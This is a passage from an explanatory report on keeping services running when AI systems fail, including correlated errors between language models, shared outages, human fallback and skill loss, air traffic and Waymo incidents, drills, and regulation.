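*c* is hard to determine. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the model to AI systems that review other AI systems. It cites an IEC 61508 range of 0.5 to 5 per cent for programmable electronics of different designs, but estimates *c* at up to 46 per cent for reviewers built on models from seven companies.

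### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before today's AI. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a computer combines the results so that one person's mistake does no harm. Estimates of its reliability often assumed that the programs failed independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 27 programmers from two universities worked from the same specification, without communicating, to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Even the worst version failed on fewer than 1 per cent of them, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten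 times as many as independent failures would have produced.

The programmers had independently made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Later work on N-version programming also found that gaps and ambiguities in specifications were an important source of shared faults. The hospital service could cause such a fault itself by telling both planners that a delivery is due "by 12". Both may plan for midnight when the hospital meant noon.

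Supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment hadn't followed their rules for developing the versions. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the failures were independent, not whether several versions are better than one. Stricter rules may well reduce shared failures, but a designer who assumes there are none will still overestimate the system's reliability. Les Hatton later showed that several versions can be usefully more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent.

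### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, have more in common than programmers at two universities, because their makers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

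Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Their score is zero if two models agree only as much as their accuracy alone would predict, and it rose steadily with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

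Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because many multiple-choice questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and two people answering independently might both choose it. But when an organisation uses one model to check another, an error they share goes undetected whatever its cause.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

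Stronger models don't necessarily fail together more often, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models with error rates *p₁* and *p₂* and a correlation *ρ* between their errors:

*chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

For rare failures of equal frequency, *ρ* is almost the same as *c*. Better models make fewer errors, but a second model catches a smaller share of them. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.3, and two strong models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.5. Both weak models are wrong together 8.8 per cent of the time, and both strong models 2.6 per cent. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong in 44 per cent of cases for the weak pair and 53 per cent for the strong pair.

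How much this matters depends on what the second system is for. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often both models are wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. If the hospital service compares two answers to a factual question, such as whether a bridge is open, it misses an error only when both systems give the same wrong answer. If it switches to the second planner because it distrusts the first, any error in the new plan can seriously disrupt the day's work.

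Other research from 2026 suggests that choosing a different supplier makes less difference than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on simple true or false claims, mostly by reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the models. That share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs. An organisation would therefore do better to test particular pairs and look for an accurate second model than to choose one by its supplier.

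*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines larger groups. In a pool of 15 models, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. By a standard formula, *n* models whose errors all have correlation *ρ* with each other are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models. At a correlation of 0.46, nine models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise this above 2.2.

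Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often all of them fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations would predict. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and a few mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared failures.

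For a second system to improve accuracy, users also need to know which answer to believe when the two systems disagree. On another set of questions, the best of Chen's 15 models was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Someone who always knew which model to believe would have been right 96.7 per cent of the time, but the automatic selectors that Chen tried achieved almost none of this gain.

These results come mostly from exam questions, and nobody seems to have measured shared errors in work like route planning. They are still a good reason not to treat a second language model as a fully independent check.

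### The outages of 3 September 2026

The rival services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped working on the morning of 3 September, which similar training can't explain. The table combines details from Xinhua with the start times of the Claude and Grok outages from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. All times are Pacific.

| Service | Began about | Ended | What the company reported |
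|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | By 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | After about 3½ hours for some services | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at about 8:17 a.m., then more errors | A routing error |

No one has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were also using the Memphis centre. Rival services that share a computing centre could fail together. According to CircleID, the cloud companies Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged a fault.

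If each service had twenty three-hour outages a year at random times, all three would be down together only about once in 350 years, so a coincidence would be surprising. But outages probably cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. One outage can also add load to other services, because users who lose one chatbot try another. The calculation gives a reason to suspect some connection, but it can't identify what the connection was. OpenAI blamed a routing error rather than a rush of users.

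The choice of backup mattered that morning. A company that used Claude could have worked for another 80 minutes with ChatGPT in reserve before ChatGPT also had problems, but with Grok in reserve it could have lost both systems within about seven minutes. Nobody could have known this beforehand, partly because customers can rarely see where their suppliers' models run. Kelly (2026), in *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, reported a call after the outages for suppliers to be more open.

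### Shared infrastructure and shared training

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen on 23 November 2026, makes a similar distinction between joint outages and joint errors. *Concentration* means that many organisations rely on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so one disruption stops them all. *Correlation* means that separate systems keep running but make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains that a pattern of similar mistakes may become visible only through complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at many companies.

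The study relies on expert opinion. Researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026, then sorted risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the zones are conceptual and have no failure probabilities attached. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study also doesn't measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost. The study's main example of a shared dependency is the worldwide computer outage of 2024, when a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices, but AI was not directly involved. As an insurer, Zurich also has its own reason to worry about correlated failures, because it loses money when many customers make claims at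 once.

The distinction is useful all the same, because the two kinds of sharing require different remedies.

| What the two AI systems share | Likely joint failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A computing centre, cloud provider or internet connection | Outage | Ask both suppliers where their models run, and use a second connection |
| One underlying model sold under two names | Outage, withdrawal or silent failure | Make suppliers name the model in the contract |
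| A source of data, such as a list of closed roads | Silent failure, or an outage if the source is down | Find a second source |
| Instructions written by the same staff | Silent failure | Have someone else read them for ambiguities |
| Training data and methods | Silent failure | Use a conventional program or a person for the essential checks |

A shared underlying model can be hard to spot. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Using both would have given a buyer almost no variety.

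Even two very different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that models which share evidence, such as one search index or one set of sensor readings, should count as a single unit because faulty evidence affects them all. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since an organisation can find a second data source, such as another list of closed roads, but can't retrain its suppliers' models.

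### What a second supplier protects against

A second supplier helps most when one company withdraws its models. In an earlier example, the hospital service lost its planner for three months and had about ten failed days while planning manually, roughly one of them because of the vans. A second planner as good as the first would return the service to its normal rate of 3.4 failed days a year, reducing the other nine to less than one.

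A second supplier may not help if a government restricts AI models. The restriction could cover every model above a certain level of ability, whoever made it, or the second product may run on the same banned model. A copy of an openly available model on the service's own computers would keep working if a supplier stopped serving it, although the law could still forbid its use.

A second planner protects against ordinary outages about as well as a dispatcher does. If it shares 10 per cent of the first planner's outages and staff can switch in time, the service would have about 0.35 failed days a year from outages, compared with 3.2 with no backup and 0.4 with the manual fallback. With both backups, it would have about 0.04. A service that already has a working manual fallback would therefore avoid only about a third of a failed day a year by adding a second planner, and might find better uses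 for the money.

A second AI system helps with silent failures only if someone uses it to check the first planner's plans. Suppose there are six silent failures a year and the second system misses 46 per cent of them, the upper estimate for reviewers from different companies. The missed failures cause 6 × 0.46 × 0.5 = 1.4 failed days a year. The dispatcher replaces the plans that the second system catches, and these cause another 6 × 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.3. The total of 1.7 is much better than the 3.0 failed days with no check, but worse than the 0.6 with the truly independent check in the earlier figures.

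*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends a conventional program with fixed rules, rather than more models, for the checks that matter most. For the hospital service, a short program could confirm that every urgent request appears in the plan. It wouldn't notice a slow route, but whatever made the planner leave out a hospital wouldn't also make the program overlook the omission. A second model is better for problems that are hard to express as rules, such as a driver's note that a loading bay is blocked.

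### Preparing to switch

A contract with a second supplier gives the hospital service a fallback only if the service can give the second planner the same work and use its answers. This depends largely on where the service keeps its prompts and data. A *prompt* is the written instruction a model receives, and wording that works well with one model may work badly with another. The service should therefore keep its rules, such as what counts as urgent and how much each van can carry, in a document of its own. It can then use that document to write a prompt for each planner.

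The service should also keep the hospitals' addresses, past requests and dispatchers' corrections in files that it controls. If they exist only in the first supplier's system, the service may lose them when the supplier withdraws the planner. The service will probably also lose any special training that the supplier gave its model, but it can keep the examples used for that training. The drivers' app has to accept plans from either planner. The service must already have the account and security approvals in place, and it must have reserved enough capacity, because other customers may be switching at the same time.

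The service can then run both planners on old requests and have dispatchers look for errors, which would also give a rough idea of how many errors the planners share. If each planner produces a bad plan on 1 per cent of days, a test on 1,000 past days should find about ten bad plans from each. Both plans would be bad on about five days if *c* were 46 per cent, on about one if it were 10 per cent, and on almost none if the errors were independent. The test could reveal that the planners share many errors, but it couldn't show that *c* was low, since even at 10 per cent there is about a one in three chance of finding no shared errors. The service would also need to repeat the test whenever either supplier updated its model.

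Testing with old requests doesn't cover outages, passwords or the staff's ability to use the second system. Zurich advises companies to test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to an alternative and keep critical work going during a disruption, and Netzwoche adds that these tests should include working without AI. The hospital service could use its second planner for real deliveries one morning a month, which would also show whether the drivers can follow its plans.

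The switch should be simple. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) warns that the rule for combining several AI systems can become a single point of failure that adding more systems cannot remove. Instead of automating the switch, the hospital service could give the job to the clerk who checks for a finished plan every ten minutes. If there is none at 6 a.m., the clerk starts the second planner. If there is no checked plan at 6.10, the dispatcher gets out the map, and the urgent deliveries can still leave at seven.

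## Can people take over when the AI fails?

Dispatchers with a map can replace the hospital service's planner only if someone notices that it has failed, the dispatchers can still plan by hand, and there are enough of them to keep up with the orders. The illustrative figure of 90 per cent for how often the manual fallback works assumes that all three conditions hold. Each tends to become less likely to hold after the planner has worked well for years.

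### Noticing the failure

Silent failures are harder to notice than outages, so many organisations have a person approve the AI's output before anyone acts on it. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because people tend to trust automated systems too much and check their output too little, which is known as *automation bias*. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns of this bias especially where work is fast and the system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. With a route plan, for example, the dispatcher sees the finished routes but not the road closures and stock counts used to produce them.

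Boredom adds to the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

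The hospital service's planner has six silent failures a year, so a dispatcher who approves one plan a day sees a bad one about every two months. Suppose the dispatcher catches only one bad plan in ten after sixty good plans in a row. Failed days from silent failures would then fall from 3.0 to about 2.8 a year, whereas the independent check reduces them to 0.6.

Frequent warnings can also make human approval meaningless. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes in Military Times how this happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often stopped with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing the key dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and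 unknowingly repeated the overdose. Six patients received overdoses and three died.

Bainbridge saw a more basic difficulty in asking operators to check a machine that was given the decision because it decides better than they do. They can't redo the calculation in the time available, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A dispatcher could probably spot a missing hospital this way, but not a route that takes twenty minutes longer than it should.

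Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one van keeps breaking down, the planner may give it shorter routes without alerting anyone, so nobody investigates until the other vans can't take on more work. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, even though a gradual decline in performance is usually an advantage in people.

Human checks can still work well when the checker has separate evidence and a task that requires using it. The Perseverance drivers could improve Claude's route because they had the rover's own pictures. A dispatcher who checks the AI's plan against the hospitals' orders should list the urgent stops before opening the plan. This takes a few minutes longer than clicking "approve", but it makes the dispatcher think about the day's deliveries before seeing the AI's plan.

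### Keeping the skill

*Ironies of Automation* is mainly about what happens after an operator notices a failure and has to take over. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regarded operators as unreliable automated as much of the work as they could and left the operators with the rest. This usually included emergencies, when an operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than before automation.

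An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. That operator also can't easily tell whether the original fault or the corrections are making the process swing.

A person taking over also needs to know what has just been happening. In manually controlled plants, operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher who takes over suddenly at 6.10 doesn't have that time, and may not know that one van has a weak battery or that a hospital called overnight to change its order.

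Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring the first automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would not have that experience. The hospital service will have the same problem when it hires a dispatcher who has never planned a day without the AI.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements of its own. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested part of that argument on 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers separated hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls, from thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next.

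The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. When the pilots arrived at the airport without the autopilot or its guidance display, they strayed from their assigned altitude 5 times out of 48, compared with 1 out of 48 with the autopilot. The group was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. None of them had been practising navigation by radio beacons, and when they had to use it instead of the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of 4,686 feet. The altitudes they missed while flying the computer's route by hand were off by an average of 732 feet. They also struggled to recognise failed instruments after the researchers secretly turned off the automatic warnings.

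About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 6.9 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. How often a pilot's mind wandered during automated flight was associated with how well they did the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep the skills used in these tasks if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

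The experiment can't directly measure a loss of skill because it doesn't show how well these pilots navigated before they had flight computers. Mengelkoch and colleagues did measure a loss in an older experiment, reported in 1971. They trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. Planning deliveries relies almost entirely on thinking skills. After two years, dispatchers will still remember how to use a map and a telephone, but they may be much slower at working out which van should go where.

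The best-known recent evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after.

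| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

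The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many examinations. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for 37 per cent of patients. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could be partly because those centres had just had an unusually good three months.

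In the last row of the table, the detection rate with AI was lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months before, although earlier trials found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose performance has already declined. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates with and without AI even if no doctor had lost any skill. A group of doctors who had never used AI, examining similar patients in the same months, would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study had none.

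Okumura and colleagues reached a more encouraging result. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes their study as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Doctors may therefore learn from the AI's markings in some settings and rely on them in others. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order.

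Even if the Polish decline was real, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on, and another in which people reading breast X-rays found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. If attention is the main problem, refresher courses may do little good. The evidence for skill loss is strongest for people who go several months without any practice, and weaker for those who still do part of the work themselves.

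### Having enough people

Even skilled dispatchers can fall behind. Suppose the hospital service receives 40 orders an hour during the day. The AI can plan 60 an hour and the staff can plan 30. These figures are again illustrative. During an outage, the backlog is

*orders waiting = (orders per hour − orders staff can plan per hour) × hours of outage*

After five hours, (40 − 30) × 5 = 50 orders are waiting. When the AI recovers, it has to plan new orders as well as the old ones, so the backlog shrinks by only 60 − 40 = 20 orders an hour and takes another 2.5 hours to clear.

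| Orders staff can plan per hour | Orders waiting after five hours | Time to clear after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 50 | 2.5 hours |
| 20 | 100 | 5 hours |

If lack of practice slows the staff by a third, from 30 orders an hour to 20, the backlog doubles and the disruption lasts ten hours instead of seven and a half. Recovery time also depends on how much spare capacity the AI has. If it could plan only 45 orders an hour, clearing even a backlog of 50 orders would take ten hours.

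The backlog's effect on the mission depends on which orders are planned first. If the planner takes the oldest first, an urgent order that arrives just as the planner recovers waits 50 minutes if 50 others are ahead of it, or 100 minutes if 100 are. But if the staff always plan urgent orders first, even a slow team can keep up with them as long as fewer than 20 of the 40 orders an hour are urgent. Only routine deliveries are then delayed, and the day need not fail. For this to work, the staff must be able to identify urgent orders without the planner.

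If the AI is withdrawn, the backlog never clears. The staff can plan 30 orders an hour, so they fall behind by another 80 in every eight-hour day, and the postponed deliveries soon become urgent. They will regain some skill by doing the work daily, but the service would still have to increase its planning capacity by a third or get the hospitals to order less often.

### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

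On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a computer system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working. It used ordinary software, not AI, but people had to take over its work. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened. NATS, the company that controls most UK air traffic, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, within about 20 seconds.

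The manual fallback was seven terminals at the Swanwick control centre, where staff normally corrected the few plans that the computer rejected. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but nobody there had been trained to enter complete plans. The staff could process about 60 plans an hour by hand, and a typical busy hour had 700 to 800.

Controllers had access to stored flight data for the next four hours, which gave them some time. But the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. Staff therefore used most of their capacity to update the data for flights already in the air, while air traffic managers kept others on the ground. At 11 a.m. they limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour, and by 1 p.m. the limit was 30.

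This protected people in the air. NATS recorded no safety incident as a direct result of the failure, which the panel called a significant achievement. But if the mission was to get passengers to their destinations, the mission failed. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people. NATS had lifted every restriction by shortly after 6 p.m., but some travellers didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and many airlines and airports had little spare capacity to catch up.

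NATS told the panel that about 200 more staff, working in shifts around the clock during the busiest seven months of the year, could replace 80 per cent of the system's capacity. It also argued that manual work on this scale would introduce too many errors to be safe. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a full manual replacement, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. When a computer does more than ten times as much work as the available staff can, they can realistically take over only the most important part of it.

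Repairing the system also depended on getting help from the right people. The engineer who could fully restart it was on call at home because of the holiday. After attempts to fix it remotely failed, the engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site. The engineers followed their usual steps for seeking more expert help and didn't contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The disruption would have been much smaller if someone had contacted the manufacturer in the first hour.

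### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

Unlike the air traffic computer, which stopped and left people with its normal workload, the AI in Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco kept running but requested help from people too often. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo has designed its taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If a car's AI is uncertain, it requests confirmation from a remote employee that the car can go, and waits for an answer.

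Most of the cars' crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the power cut caused many cars to request confirmation at about the same time. In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that requests rose far above the usual level at around 5 p.m., about five hours after the first lights failed. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

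Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic or other drivers. In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 cars stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

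The delays affected emergency services that needed the cars out of the way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that its records probably miss many incidents.

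Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, about 50 assistants would be busy at any moment, so 70 would normally be enough. But if a power cut made 829 of the cars need one minute of help every ten minutes, those cars alone would keep 83 assistants busy. These rates are invented, but they show that a staff large enough to handle separate problems can be too small when many cars have the same problem at once.

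Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended the service earlier, before the requests overwhelmed its staff. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests.

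This second change gives the cars more authority so that they depend less on people. It may well be worthwhile, given how many dark junctions the cars crossed successfully. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and with fewer of them, people will have fewer chances to stop a car that has misjudged a junction.

### Drills, rotation and scheduled manual work

The hospital service can use three methods to keep its fallback working. In a *drill*, staff rehearse what they would do if the AI failed. With *rotation*, they take turns checking the AI and planning by hand, so that the skill doesn't depend on one person. With *scheduled manual work*, they regularly do part of the real job without the AI, even when nothing is wrong. A switch-off test can show whether the fallback works on a particular day, while these methods are meant to keep it working, though they take staff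 time.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She did not test either proposal. The 1971 experiment supports practising thinking skills more often than hand-eye skills, and US flying rules make a similar distinction. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments.

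Casner and colleagues found little direct evidence that practice helps. They found no significant link between pilots' recent hand-flying practice and their performance during arrival and approach. But most of the pilots had kept those skills, so practice had little left to improve. None had recently practised the old method of navigation, so the study couldn't show whether practice would have prevented their worst mistakes.

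The colonoscopy results are less reassuring. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, far more manual work than most organisations would schedule. If the decline in their detection rate was real and the AI caused it, even that much manual work didn't prevent it. But a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, and Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and learning how well it worked. So when dispatchers plan by hand, they should compare their plan with the AI's afterwards and discuss any late deliveries.

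Rotation follows the same logic by giving every dispatcher some practice and limiting how long anyone has to watch a screen. But neither Bainbridge nor Casner and colleagues measured its effect, and a long rotation may leave too much time between turns. If six dispatchers share one manual morning a week, each gets a turn only every six weeks.

Drills can at least reveal problems that individual practice would not. During the air traffic failure, NATS held telephone conferences for airlines and airports, but the system couldn't cope with so many callers. The panel thought a realistic test would have revealed this beforehand. It recommended that the whole industry regularly rehearse major failures, since systems and staff change. It noted that other sectors commonly do this, but gave no measurements of how much it helps. A report on NATS's December 2014 failure had already discussed a serious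 lack of joint planning.

San Francisco wants regulators to require similar exercises from driverless car companies. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency and may find that a phone number is missing or that nobody has the authority to suspend the service. They won't learn how long callers wait when thirty call at once. Waymo had a small warning of this problem in June 2025, when emergency dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline without getting an effective response.

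The hospital service needs a drill with a realistic workload to find out whether it has enough people. It could give the dispatchers copies of an earlier day's orders at 40 an hour for five hours, while the AI continues to plan the real deliveries. The service would count the orders they planned and check whether any urgent ones were late. If they planned only 20 an hour instead of the expected 30, a five-hour outage would leave 100 orders waiting, and the service could retrain the dispatchers or call in help sooner.

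The drill should also vary. Bainbridge warned that trainers can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as set procedures. One drill might start with a blank screen, another with a plan that omits a hospital, and a third with a missing list of orders. Bainbridge also warned that operators who see too many artificial failures will stop trusting the system, so the service should tell staff afterwards which errors it planted.

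These drills become more necessary as the AI becomes more reliable. With four outages a year, the dispatchers get some real practice at taking over. If the planner stopped only once in five years, many of them would never have taken over outside a drill.

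## What do laws, standards and regulators require?

When an AI system works well, an organisation can easily keep postponing its drills until nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. Some governments and regulators therefore require preparation. Depending on the rule, this may mean having a fallback, planning how to leave a supplier, or setting a limit on how long a service can be interrupted. The strictest rules apply to banks and insurers, so they would not cover the invented hospital service.

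### Rules that call for a fallback

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers the widest range of organisations. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must make them accurate, secure and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't need a backup if they can make the system resilient in another way. Article 15 doesn't specify how much redundancy is enough, whereas ISO 26262 sets out exactly how two car parts may share a requirement.

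High-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment, safety components in electricity and water supply, and deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The hospital service's planner would be a borderline case because it sets the order of urgent medical deliveries but doesn't dispatch emergency crews.

None of these duties applies yet, so there is no record of compliance with Article 15. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the supporting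 technical standards first. Once the rules apply, regulators can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Even then, Article 15 will do little about dependence, because it is mainly a rule about reliability and binds the provider, not the organisation that relies on the system. Spare servers may keep the route planner running through a power cut, but they won't help if the provider withdraws it. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it, but not to keep enough dispatchers to do the planning without it.

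The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required federal departments to have recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a higher-impact system they used became unavailable. The directive covers software that makes or assists administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a permit. It binds federal departments but not private companies, and the 2023 version exempted seven officers of Parliament, including the Auditor General.

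This requirement may no longer exist. In autumn 2024 officials proposed deleting it because the government's general security policy already covered continuity, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) leaves it out. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, but the summary in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* doesn't mention removing the requirement.

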